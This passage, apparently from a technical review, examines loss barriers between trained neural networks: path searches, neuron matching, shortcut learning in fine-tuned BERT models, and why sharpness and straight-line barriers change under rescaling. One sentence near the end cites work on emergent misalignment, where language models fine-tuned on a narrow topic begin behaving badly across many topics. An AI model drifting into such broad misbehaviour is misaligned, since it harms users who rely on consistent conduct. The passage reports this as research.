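3. Train the network for a few steps until the loss is back under a threshold.
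4. Repeat, and bring in further layers in order from input to output.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training loss never rose above 0.006. The search gave similar results across random seeds, and it also worked on newer image architectures and between networks trained with different settings. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applies the search to small models that learn addition modulo 97 and finds a path on which the training loss stays below 0.0015.

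Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the search to a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, which matches photographs with captions. They moved the layers in an order suited to each architecture and replaced SGD with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. On NanoCLIP, the peak training loss along the path was 6.69 with Draxler and colleagues' method and 0.09 with the new search. For the diffusion model, the peaks were 0.17 and 0.03.

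The diffusion models also show that networks along a low-loss path can differ in quality. Yao and colleagues took 41 models from their path and generated 1,000 images with each. Most models between the ends scored worse than those at the ends on a standard measure of image quality, although their training losses were about the same.

### A barrier between two copies of the same function

A small example shows how a barrier can arise without any difference in what two networks do. Take a network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. Let the correct output be x, and the loss

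L(a, b) = ½ (ab − 1)²

The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss and compute the same function, so they have the same generalisation error. But on any continuous path between them, a goes from 1 to −1 and must pass through zero, where ab = 0 and the loss is ½. The loss along the straight line between them never exceeds ½, so the path barrier is exactly ½.

Now add a second hidden unit with weights c and d. The output becomes (ab + cd)x and the loss ½(ab + cd − 1)². If the new unit starts and ends at zero, it can take over the work while the first unit changes sign:

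| Step | a | b | c | d | ab + cd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 |
| Raise c to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 |
| Lower b to 0 while raising d to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 |
| Take a from 1 to −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 |
| Lower b to −1 while lowering d to 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 |
| Lower c to 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 |

The sum equals 1 throughout every step, so the loss is zero along the whole path and the path barrier has vanished. The straight-line barrier is still 0.5, because all four weights are zero at the line's midpoint.

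Draxler and colleagues give a similar example with a network that computes exclusive-or, in which two hidden neurons cannot exchange roles without the network getting some input wrong. A third neuron can stand in for one of them during the exchange. Berfin Şimşek and colleagues proved in 2021 that extra neurons can also connect solutions in deeper networks. If the smallest network able to reach zero loss does so only at isolated points, which differ in the order of their neurons, adding one neuron to each layer joins these points into a single connected set. Spare neurons are therefore a plausible reason why barriers are lower in wide networks.

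### Matching neurons

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer does not change a network's function, but it can create a large barrier on the straight line between the original and reordered networks. Suppose network A adds the outputs of two hidden neurons, max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), and network B has the same neurons in the opposite order. For the input (1, −1), both networks output 1. Halfway between A and B, both neurons compute max(0, ½x₁ + ½x₂), so the output for this input is 0. Renumbering B's neurons to match A's makes the networks identical and removes the barrier.

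In 2021, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that differences in neuron order account for nearly all straight-line barriers between SGD solutions. They proposed that, if the network is wide enough, one can reorder the neurons of most solutions so that the line between any two of them has no barrier. They proved a version of this for untrained networks with random weights and one very wide hidden layer.

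A direct test would have to search through all the orderings, and a single layer with 512 neurons has more than 10^1,000 of them. Entezari and colleagues used an indirect test alongside a partial search. They made randomly shuffled copies of one trained network and measured the barriers between the copies. In more than 3,000 trained networks of various architectures, these barriers were close to those between independently trained networks. Shuffled copies have identical test errors, so a straight-line barrier of ordinary size can occur without any difference in generalisation. This result does not show that independent solutions are shuffled copies of each other, since two unrelated networks could have equally high barriers for other reasons.

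Before any reordering, straight-line barriers are a poor guide to test error across architectures. These are Entezari and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with the barrier measured in training error:

| Network | Straight-line barrier | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Two convolutional layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| VGG-16 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

A barrier of 0.90 means that the network midway between the two solutions does no better than chance. In the two shallow architectures, barriers and test errors both rose as the datasets became harder, but the deep networks had the highest barriers and the lowest test errors. As the shallow networks became wider, the barrier rose until they were about wide enough to fit the training data, then fell.

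Deeper networks may have higher barriers partly because averaging two networks shrinks their weights. The average of two unrelated weights with the same variance has half that variance, so it is typically 0.71 times as large. In a plain 20-layer network with no normalisation, averaging would shrink the output signal to about 0.71²⁰ ≈ 0.001 times its normal size. The averaged network would fail even if the two original networks had learned very similar things.

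In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa published practical methods for finding a good ordering, under the name *Git Re-Basin*. One method pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs. Another needs no data and pairs neurons with similar weights. Pairing the h neurons of a single layer is an assignment problem, like giving each of h workers one of h jobs at the lowest total cost, and a standard algorithm solves it in a number of steps proportional to h³. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes another kind of method, which searches directly for the ordering that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint.

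With these methods, Ainsworth and colleagues removed the straight-line barrier between independently trained networks, but Kiss and colleagues point out that this worked only with layer normalisation and in networks 16 to 32 times as wide as usual. Keller Jordan and colleagues later extended it to other networks by rescaling the neurons' outputs, which still vary too little in the middle of the line after matching. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that a straight line between raw weights still usually crosses a barrier, but often doesn't once researchers have accounted for the network's symmetries.

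The conjecture requires each network to have one ordering of its neurons that works with all the other networks, so matching two networks at a time tests only part of it. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes a method that gives a collection of networks a common ordering, so that matching A to B, B to C and C back to A returns every neuron to its original place.

### Experts and transformers

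Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, extended neuron matching to layers that contain several small networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes to the output. Reordering the experts together with their gate weights leaves the layer's output unchanged, as does reordering the neurons inside each expert. They prove that, apart from special cases and symmetries inside the experts, the only other change that preserves the output is adding the same function to every gate score, which does not affect the barrier.

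Their algorithm first pairs the experts, either by gate weights or by a summary of internal weights that does not depend on neuron order, and then matches the neurons within each pair. They tested it on image and language transformers with 2 to 16 experts per layer and found low-loss straight lines in every case.

A test of the pairing of experts used image transformers with four experts in one layer, few enough to try all 24 orderings. The algorithm's choice ranked between second and fifth on average. It achieved more than 96% of the best ordering's reduction in barrier height relative to the line between the unmatched networks. With the experts in the wrong order, the barrier could be nearly as high as without any matching, even after the neurons were matched.

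However, these networks were easier to connect without a barrier than networks trained from scratch. Tran and colleagues took a trained transformer, replaced one or more of its feedforward blocks with randomly initialised experts, and trained only the new parts, so all the other weights were the same at both ends of the line. Kiss and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Alexander Theus and colleagues with the first barrier-free lines between transformers, which required a wider class of symmetries than reordering.

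### What a measured barrier depends on

A path search gives only an upper bound on the barrier, and that bound can be very loose. In the NanoCLIP result, two searches on the same kind of model gave bounds that differ by a factor of 74. The path with the higher peak consisted of 13 points, fixed or movable, joined by straight segments. The better search took 8,600 steps and ran for 77 hours on one graphics processor, so its path had far more freedom to bend.

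Garipov and colleagues search for a curve with low average loss, but the barrier is the maximum loss on the curve. A spike of height 1 that covers 1% of the curve adds only about 0.005 to 0.01 to the average, so the search may not remove it.

The same problem affects neuron matching, because no fast method guarantees the best ordering in a network with several hidden layers. A barrier that remains after matching could come from a poor match.

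Some of the long bars that Barannikov and colleagues found may likewise come from failed searches. Running the layer-wise search on their constant-rate networks would show whether those bars remain.

Li, Tao and Wang (2023), in *Landscape Classification Through Coupling Method*, estimate barrier height without searching for paths. They run two noisy descents on the same surface and record how long they take to meet. If H is the highest barrier separating any minimum from the lowest one, the rate at which unmatched pairs meet is proportional to exp(−2H/ε²), where ε is the strength of the noise. H can therefore be estimated by measuring the rate at several noise levels. On a test surface whose barrier is 0.896, the estimate was 0.869. The comparison of three small networks in the previous section uses this method, but the largest of them had only 501 weights. Each estimate needs so many runs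 that the method is not yet practical for networks of ordinary size.

Even a perfectly measured straight-line barrier depends on the scale of the network's outputs. Consider a classifier with two classes and let the margin be the score by which the correct label wins, negative if it loses. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−margin)). Suppose two networks classify every training example correctly with margin m, and the network halfway between them gets every example wrong by the same margin. If the midpoint is the highest point on the line, the barrier is

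log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^(−m)) = m

With m = 5, the loss is 0.007 at the ends and 5.007 in the middle. Doubling the weights of the last layer in both networks doubles all the scores along the line, so the barrier becomes 10. No predicted label changes, and the test error stays exactly the same. If only a tenth of the examples flip in the middle and the rest keep their margin, the barrier is m/10, and it doubles in the same way. Training with this kind of loss tends to keep increasing the margins after the network has fitted its data, so a longer run could raise the barrier without making the network any worse. Measuring the barrier in classification error, as Frankle and colleagues did, avoids the problem. (Rescaling other layers raises further difficulties, which a later section examines.)

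Path barriers cannot grow without limit in this way. Leaving weight decay aside, a path can shrink the first network's last layer to zero, change the other weights to those of the second network, and then grow the second network's last layer. When the last layer is zero, every class gets the same probability, and the loss on CIFAR-10 is log 10 ≈ 2.3. Since cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, the loss never exceeds this value while the last layer shrinks or grows, provided both networks start with a lower loss. Any two trained CIFAR-10 classifiers therefore have a path barrier below 2.3. One of Tian and colleagues' reruns ended with a peak of 1.5, which is not much better than this trivial path.

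### Small differences and remaining barriers

Low barriers could still be informative if they differed systematically and by more than the error in measuring them. Draxler and colleagues' published figures offer some support for this. Across their 14 architectures on CIFAR-10, the rise in training loss from the minima to the saddle has a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 with test error. On CIFAR-100 the correlation is about 0.77.

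But the training loss at the minima ranks the architectures even better, with correlations of about 0.99 and 0.97, and it requires no search. Both comparisons are also between different architectures. Barrier heights would presumably differ even less between networks of the same architecture trained in the same way. Tian and colleagues' four reruns varied by 1.0 in peak loss, more than three times the largest barrier in Draxler and colleagues' results, and a search that unreliable could not detect such small differences.

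Some barriers also remain after every known correction. In *BUMP*, from November 2026, Kiss and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at several widths and matched their neurons by weight. The straight-line barriers were still large at the standard width and at twice that width. Matching has therefore not removed the barriers from networks of ordinary width, though this does not refute the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues, which concerns networks that are wide enough. Straight-line barriers also remain between the text classifiers of Juneja and colleagues, discussed in the next section.

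The main finding of *BUMP* is that test accuracy can rise near the ends of the line between two matched networks. In networks 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way towards a matched network raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, compared with 0.12 points at eight times the width and 0.05 at four times. Moving towards an unmatched network slightly lowered accuracy, and moving in a random direction made no difference. Kiss and colleagues ruled out rescaled outputs and noisier outputs as simple explanations for the gain.

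Test accuracy can rise along the line between two networks before it falls towards the middle, and the barrier's height does not measure this rise. The gain is too small to matter much in practice, and it does not help to rank the two networks, since both benefit about equally. It still suggests that the surface between matched networks contains information about generalisation, though perhaps not at the point where the barrier is.

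### Flat paths that training does not follow

Di Carlo and colleagues use a simple model to explain why, in the experiments described earlier, training drifted back to the ends of a flat path. Let y be the position along a valley and x the distance from its floor, with loss

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

The floor has zero loss everywhere, so there is no barrier, but the curvature g of the walls changes along the valley. Noise of strength T keeps x moving around with variance T/g(y). On average, this pushes the run towards places where the walls are less steep, just as if the floor had a height of

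½ T log g(y)

Di Carlo and colleagues leave out the ½, which doubles the push but does not change its direction. They call the resulting obstacle an entropic barrier. If the curvature in one direction rises from 10 at the end of the path to 40 in the middle, a run that has had time to settle is half as likely to be at a given point in the middle as at one near the end. If it rises this much in 20 directions, the probability falls by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. In their wide ResNets, the curvature rose throughout the measured spectrum, so many directions contributed.

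Entropic barriers can also remain when loss barriers have largely disappeared. Following a design by Frankle and colleagues, Di Carlo and colleagues partly trained a ResNet-20, copied it, and trained the copies on the same data in different orders. The later they made the copies, the lower the loss barrier on the straight line between the trained copies. Curvature still rose along the line for later splits, when the loss barrier was largely gone. They found the same with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

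Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of paths may bias these results. Many low-loss paths connect two networks, and the ones their search finds may be unusually sharp in the middle. This is less likely because the straight lines between copies showed a similar rise in curvature. A better test would be to find the low-loss path with the lowest curvature and check whether curvature rises more along it for networks with higher test error. The entropic barrier explains why training stays where it is, but there is currently no evidence that its height predicts how well a network generalises.

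## The view that barriers separate different learned rules, not better and worse networks

Two networks can give the same right answers for different reasons. Juneja and colleagues, and a group led by Ekdeep Singh Lubana, argue that a barrier on the straight line between two networks is a sign that they rely on different rules. In their view, which network does better depends on the test data.

### Ordinary and shifted test data

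Generalisation error is measured on new data from the same source as the training set. In use, a network may also receive data from other sources, on which a rule that worked in training no longer works. Researchers call such data shifted, or out-of-distribution.

Networks with similar error on ordinary test data can differ widely in their error on other data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer, and all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data.

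McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut, lexical overlap, is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This leads to the wrong conclusion that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". On pairs where this shortcut fails, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

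### Clusters of text classifiers

Juneja and colleagues examined whether the loss surface separates the models that use the shortcut from those that don't. They used the same 100 models, plus 100 BERTs fine-tuned to spot duplicate questions (QQP) and 48 fine-tuned to spot ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). Within each task, the models differed only in their random seed.

Their measure, the convexity gap, is the largest barrier on any segment of the straight line between two models. Suppose the loss starts at 0.50, falls to 0.40, rises to 0.46 in the middle, falls back to 0.40 and ends at 0.50. The barrier between the ends is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.50, but the convexity gap is 0.06. They computed this gap for every pair of models, mainly using the loss on held-out data, and grouped models with small gaps between them.

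On each task they found a large cluster and a small one. The small cluster had 12 models on MNLI and a single model on CoLA. The table gives average scores. F1 and the Matthews correlation (MCC) both equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Task | Test data | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS, lexical overlap fails (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
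| QQP | Ordinary (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP, questions with reordered words (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Ordinary (MCC) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Sentences from other linguistics papers (MCC) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Models in the larger cluster take account of sentence structure, but this leads them to another shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies every clause inside it. That fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply that the artist slept. Models that do well on such examples tend to be in the bag-of-words cluster, presumably because they don't recognise clauses. So each cluster does better on a different part of HANS.

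The results on the other two tasks are less clear. The QQP clusters differ by only 0.012 in how they handle reordered words, and Juneja and colleagues concede that word order may not be what separates them. On CoLA, the lone model was better at judging unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) re-examines the 100 MNLI models and describes sorting them by HANS accuracy and by connectivity as essentially equivalent, which is slightly too strong. The best model in the smaller cluster scored about 16% on the lexical-overlap pairs. The larger cluster had a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 11 points, so some of its models probably scored no higher.

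The clusters also differ on ordinary data, which counts against the idea that neither side is better. On QQP, the best model in the smaller cluster was five standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean. The barriers therefore sorted identically trained models by ordinary test error, though the differences were under one percentage point. This result calls for caution because the official test labels are not public, so Juneja and colleagues measured the gaps and the ordinary scores on the same held-out examples. On MNLI, gaps in the training loss also tracked HANS accuracy, so it should be possible to test ordinary error more cleanly using those gaps.

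Cluster membership predicted HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of each minimum did, but it is not obvious that barriers explain this. The correlation with HANS accuracy had an absolute value of only 0.49 when clusters were based on the usual straight-line barrier, compared with more than 0.65 when they were based on the convexity gap. Distance between the weights, which does not depend on the loss, separated the models about as well as the convexity gap did.

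Longer training would probably not have merged the clusters. On QQP, models near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one, but those near the smaller cluster's centre moved closer to that centre. Differences in neuron order probably don't explain the barriers either, because an algorithm that matches neurons between models left every neuron in place. The barriers lie on straight paths between models, though, and Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths of low loss between the clusters.

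RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but more pretraining, showed barriers of similar size without clear clusters, and did better on HANS. The clusters also largely disappeared in BERT when the researchers trained the final layer by itself before fine-tuning the rest.

### Planted cues

Juneja and colleagues had to infer from test scores what their models had learned. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, avoided this by adding the cues themselves. In their version of CIFAR-10, the position of a 3 × 3 pixel box indicates the class. In CIFAR-100, they used both the colour and the position of the box. For a third dataset, Dominoes, they attached a picture of a garment to each CIFAR-10 photograph, with one type of garment for each class.

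"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on images with and without a added box whose position indicated the class. It tested what each network relied on by moving the box at random, or by keeping the box and swapping the photograph. Curved paths of low loss connected networks that used the box to networks that ignored it, but straight paths between them crossed a loss barrier, even after neuron matching.

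From this they conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two networks, even after accounting for symmetries, the networks must rely on different mechanisms. They count mechanisms as different when some change to the input, such as moving the box, affects one network's loss but not the other's.

They prove that simple networks with one hidden layer cannot be linearly connected if they rely on cues of different complexity. A cue's complexity is roughly the number of pieces in the boundary needed to read the class off it. So in this setting, different rules produce barriers. But inferring different rules from a barrier requires the converse, that barriers occur only between different rules, which the theorem does not establish.

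Different rules don't always produce barriers. Lubana and colleagues note that any two solutions of a linear model can be joined without a barrier, whatever inputs they rely on. The settings (1, 0) and (1, 5) in the section on high barriers are an example.

The conjecture would also be hard to refute. Kiss and colleagues still found barriers between ResNet-20 networks of ordinary width after matching their neurons. A defender could reply that the matching was poor, or that the networks differ in some rule nobody has tested. The second reply is always available, because researchers test for rules by changing the input and can try only a finite number of changes.

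The fine-tuning experiments are more persuasive because Lubana and colleagues created barriers on purpose. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images, 60% of which had the box, and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without it. Their own method adds one term that raises the loss on the straight line back to the original network, and another that makes the network represent each class alike with and without the box.

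| Test accuracy after | No box | Correct box | Box in random position | Correct box, random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, low learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Fine-tuning with both extra terms | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

The first network still follows the box when the photograph shows something else, while the second ignores the box. In a related experiment, networks fine-tuned at low or medium learning rates generally stayed linearly connected to the original and kept using the box. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate produced a barrier and removed the reliance on the box.

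Which network is better depends on the test. If 60% of the test images have a correct box, as in the original training data, the first network, which uses the shortcut, gets about 90% right and the second about 73%. The first network therefore has the lower generalisation error in the strict sense. If the boxes are in random positions, its accuracy is 56 points lower than the second network's.

A barrier does not guarantee a good rule either. On Dominoes, Lubana and colleagues tried the barrier term without the other term. The resulting network scored 74.2% on photographs alone, but only 40.4% when the correct garment was attached. Unlike the original network, it had apparently learned to go against the cue, which is hardly a better rule.

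### Why a barrier cannot pick the better network

A straight-line barrier between two networks is the same in both directions, so any rule that predicts test error from it alone must give both networks the same prediction, however much they differ.

With many networks, one can see which are in the minority and guess that the majority is better. This guess would have been right on MNLI's lexical-overlap pairs and on QQP, but wrong on CoLA, where the one model outside the main cluster had the best score of all 48 on shifted data. If its isolation were unrelated to its score, it would have come first only about one time in 48, but this is still evidence from a single model.

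Barriers alone don't show which network is better. Bar length, the least the loss must rise on a path from a minimum to a point of lower loss, also depends on which minimum has the lower training loss. Whether that helps depends on the rules the networks learned. Suppose networks A and C rely on a box planted in the images and have training losses of 0.008 and 0.010, while B relies on the photograph and has a loss of 0.012. The loss falls steadily from C to A, so C's bar has length zero. If every path from B to the others climbs to 0.10, B's bar has length 0.088. B is the best of the three on images without a reliable box, yet its bar is longer than C's.

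Someone who knows how a reference model from each cluster performs on HANS can use cluster membership to make a fair guess about the other models. But that requires testing the reference models, and it would usually be simpler to test every model. Testing all 100 MNLI models on HANS takes 100 evaluations, whereas comparing them with each other took 4,950 linear paths between models and 114 hours of GPU time. A reference model would be more useful if its reliability were known from long use that nobody could quickly repeat, since each new model would then need only one path, to the reference model.

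A missing barrier is weak evidence that two networks behave alike. *Flat oceans* (2026) finds, in preliminary results, that the outputs of networks that share their early training can vary appreciably along a straight line of low loss. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that networks within one linearly connected region share only a fraction of their predictions, at least when they do not fit the data perfectly.

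### Later evidence from language models

One 2022 study appears to be a counterexample. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned the language model T5 on MNLI with different seeds and found no notable barriers. But they repeated each comparison only three times. If the T5 models had split 88 to 12 like the BERT models, both models in each of three random pairs would have come from the same cluster about half the time. Qin and colleagues did find barriers when they trained only small added modules from different starting weights.

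In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) confirmed that small chance differences in training can produce barriers. They made two copies of a network, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. In a ResNet-20, changing one weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier. Neuron matching did not lower it, and higher barriers went with larger differences in the networks' internal representations. This fits the idea that barriers separate different functions, although Kwok and colleagues did not identify the rules the networks had learned.

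Kwok and colleagues also found barriers in fine-tuned BERT models and in OLMo, a larger language model that they fine-tuned on maths problems. The RoBERTa result had suggested that longer pretraining might get rid of separate clusters, but in the BERT experiments the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks.

The most recent evidence comes from models with eight or nine billion weights. In *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on 5,000 examples in English or in another language. They tested mixtures of the two adapters in that other language. Accuracy hardly ever dipped between the adapters in judging sentence pairs or answering questions about a text.

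For maths, only four combinations of model and language met Lee and colleagues' conditions. Accuracy dipped between the two adapters for Llama 3.1-8B in Bengali and Qwen3-8B in Thai, where the adapters scored about equally. For Qwen3-8B in Bengali and Swahili, the English adapter was worse, and accuracy rose steadily towards the other one. Lee and colleagues count these pairs as unconnected too, because they also require equal scores. Barriers therefore appeared only between adapters that scored about equally, which fits the view that barriers mark differences in kind. But four pairs are very few, the adapters had different training data, and the dips are in test accuracy, not training loss.

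Other work shows that seeds still matter on shifted data, but it does not measure barriers. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) uses versions of the 410-million-weight Pythia language model that differ only in their pretraining seed. After the same fine-tuning, they scored between 0.30 and 0.54 on questions that require combining two learned facts. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) finds that some runs keep switching between two grammatical rules, although their training loss and ordinary accuracy are stable. Such runs do not obviously fit the view that each basin corresponds to one rule.

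A better-behaved solution is also not always easy to find. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied language models that start to behave badly across many topics after fine-tuning on a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they varied the learning schedule to reach other minima, but found no convincing runs that behaved better overall at a similar or lower training loss.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full test of Juneja and colleagues on a current language model. The test would require fine-tuning dozens of copies with one recipe and grouping them by the barriers in training loss between them, before comparing the groups on ordinary and shifted data.

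## Whether the answer survives a change of parameters

A network's test error depends only on the function it computes, and many weight settings compute the same function. If a measure gives those settings different values, it depends on something besides the function. Sharpness and the straight-line barrier both do this. The path barrier and bar length are much less sensitive to the choice of setting, though not in every case.

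### Rescaling two layers

The standard objection to sharpness comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They start from the ReLU, the rule max(0, z) that many networks apply to each neuron's input. For any positive α, max(0, αz) = α max(0, z). Multiplying one layer's weights by α therefore multiplies its outputs by α, and dividing the next layer's weights by α undoes the change:

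(θ₁, θ₂) → (αθ₁, θ₂/α)

The network gives the same output for every input, but the Hessian changes. Second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of α², those within the second layer grow by the same factor, and the mixed ones stay the same.

The loss ½(ab − 1)² from the section on missing barriers has only two weights, so one can work this out by hand. It has no ReLU, but rescaling works in the same way. Wherever ab = 1, the loss is zero, the network's output equals its input x, and the Hessian is

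| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | a² |

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The larger one is 2 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so the second setting is about 50 times as sharp, though it computes the same function. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) applies this kind of rescaling to a two-layer ReLU network, which changes the eigenvalues but not the predictions.

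At any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, Dinh and colleagues can choose α to make the top eigenvalue larger than any given number. In deeper networks, they can do the same to at least r − n eigenvalues at once, where r is the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian and n is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

Rescaling also changes the sharpness measure used by Keskar and colleagues, which is the highest loss within a small distance of the minimum. If α shrinks the first layer until its total size equals that distance, the search region includes a network whose first layer is all zeros and whose output therefore doesn't depend on its input. In the two-weight example, the highest loss within 0.1 of (1, 1) is about 0.011, but within 0.1 of (0.1, 10) it is at least 0.5. Dinh and colleagues could not extend the argument to a variant that searches only a random subset of directions.

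Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original idea, the size of the connected region where the loss stays low, has the opposite defect. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, that region has infinite volume around every minimum where neither layer is all zeros, so all these minima count as equally flat. In the example, the loss is below 0.005 in the strip where ab is within 0.1 of 1. The area of this strip between a = 1 and a = A is 0.2 ln A, which grows without limit. Huang and colleagues got a finite volume by counting only the part of the region that straight rays from the minimum can reach. But if the rays cover all directions evenly, rescaling multiplies this volume by α^(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If the first layer has 1,000 more weights than the second, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the volume by about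 10³⁰¹.

How much this objection matters depends on whether training ever ends at the lopsided copies. Dinh and colleagues prove that very sharp minima with good generalisation exist, but they don't show that SGD finds them. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) adds that rescaling also changes the gradient, so the same objection would count against gradient-based training, which still works well. The reply is fair, since a measure can rank the networks that training produces without ranking every network one could construct, but the measure's success would then depend partly on where training tends to end and could disappear if the training recipe changes.

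### Changing coordinates

Rescaling moves to another point on the same loss surface, while a change of coordinates changes the surface itself by describing the same network with different numbers.

Suppose a model has one positive weight w, and its loss has two minima, at w = 1 and w = 8, both with curvature 1. A barrier 0.3 high separates them. Now let w = u³ and treat u as the weight. At a minimum, the new curvature is the old one times (dw/du)², and dw/du = 3u². The minima are now at u = 1 and u = 2, with curvatures of 9 and 144. The change of parameter has made one minimum 16 times as sharp as the other, but the barrier is still 0.3 high.

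People do train networks in unusual coordinates. Weight normalisation, for instance, replaces a neuron's weight vector with a length s and a direction v/‖v‖. Multiplying v by a positive number changes the curvature with respect to v but not the function the network computes, so every minimum has copies that are arbitrarily sharp or flat. Dinh and colleagues conclude that a correlation between flatness and generalisation has no meaning until somebody specifies the coordinates. Agreeing to use the ordinary weights would deal with coordinate changes but not with rescaling, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are both ordinary weight settings.

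### Why path barriers and bar lengths survive

The ridge in the last example kept its height because a change of coordinates moves points without changing their loss. The same holds for any map between old and new weights that is one-to-one and continuous in both directions (a homeomorphism). Such a map turns every continuous path in the old weights into a continuous path in the new ones, with the same losses in the same order. The highest loss on each path is therefore unchanged, and so is the lowest of these maxima, which determines the height of the barrier.

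The path barrier and bar length depend only on the loss along continuous paths, so a continuous, invertible change of parameters alters neither. Barannikov and colleagues stated this for bars in 2019 and presented it as an advantage over the Hessian in their 2026 paper.

Rescaling needs a separate argument because it moves the network in parameter space. As t goes from 0 to 1, the path (α^t θ₁, α^(−t) θ₂) runs from the original network to the rescaled one. Every network along it computes the same function, so the loss is constant. In the example, the path from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is (10^t, 10^(−t)), and the path barrier is zero. A path from the rescaled network to any other can first return to the original without changing the loss and then follow the old route, so rescaling cannot raise the path barrier. The same argument in reverse shows that rescaling cannot lower the barrier.

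Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, give a general formula for such constant-loss paths, and it covers more than ReLU networks. A transformer's attention layers, for example, multiply the query and key weight matrices together, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them does not change the result.

Some weight symmetries do change path barriers, though. As the earlier section showed, the barrier between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is ½. Zhao and colleagues prove that such barriers also occur in larger linear networks, with l square layers and training data that determine the solution completely. All zero-loss settings of such a network compute the same function, but they form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, however wide the layers are, and any path between pieces raises the loss. A network with three layers of one weight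 each has four pieces, and adding a shortcut past the first two layers reduces them to three.

Bar length is less affected by flips and swaps. Any weight symmetry turns a path from a minimum to a lower point into a path from the copy to a lower point, with the same losses along it. The copy therefore has the same bar length, whether or not a level path connects it to the original. However, copies have exactly equal losses, which causes a problem in one case. No point is lower than (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so both bars are infinite under the path definition. Under the rule for merging pools, the two pools meet at ½ and one bar has to end there, but nothing determines which.

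The invariance also requires the change of coordinates to be one-to-one. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w, and its loss is ½(w − 1)², which has a single minimum and no barriers. Writing w = ab describes the same set of functions with two weights but creates a barrier of ½ between the minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A continuous many-to-one description like this can raise a path barrier but never lower it, because every path in a and b gives a path in w with the same losses.

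### Why straight-line barriers do not survive

A straight line stops being straight when the coordinates bend, and it has no way to follow a curved valley. On the line from (1, 1) to (α, 1/α), the product ab is highest halfway, and the barrier is

½ [ (α + 1/α − 2) / 4 ]²

| Second network | Top Hessian eigenvalue | Straight-line barrier from (1, 1) | Path barrier from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.008 | 0 |
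| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 2.05 | 0 |
| (100, 0.01) | 10,000 | 300 | 0 |

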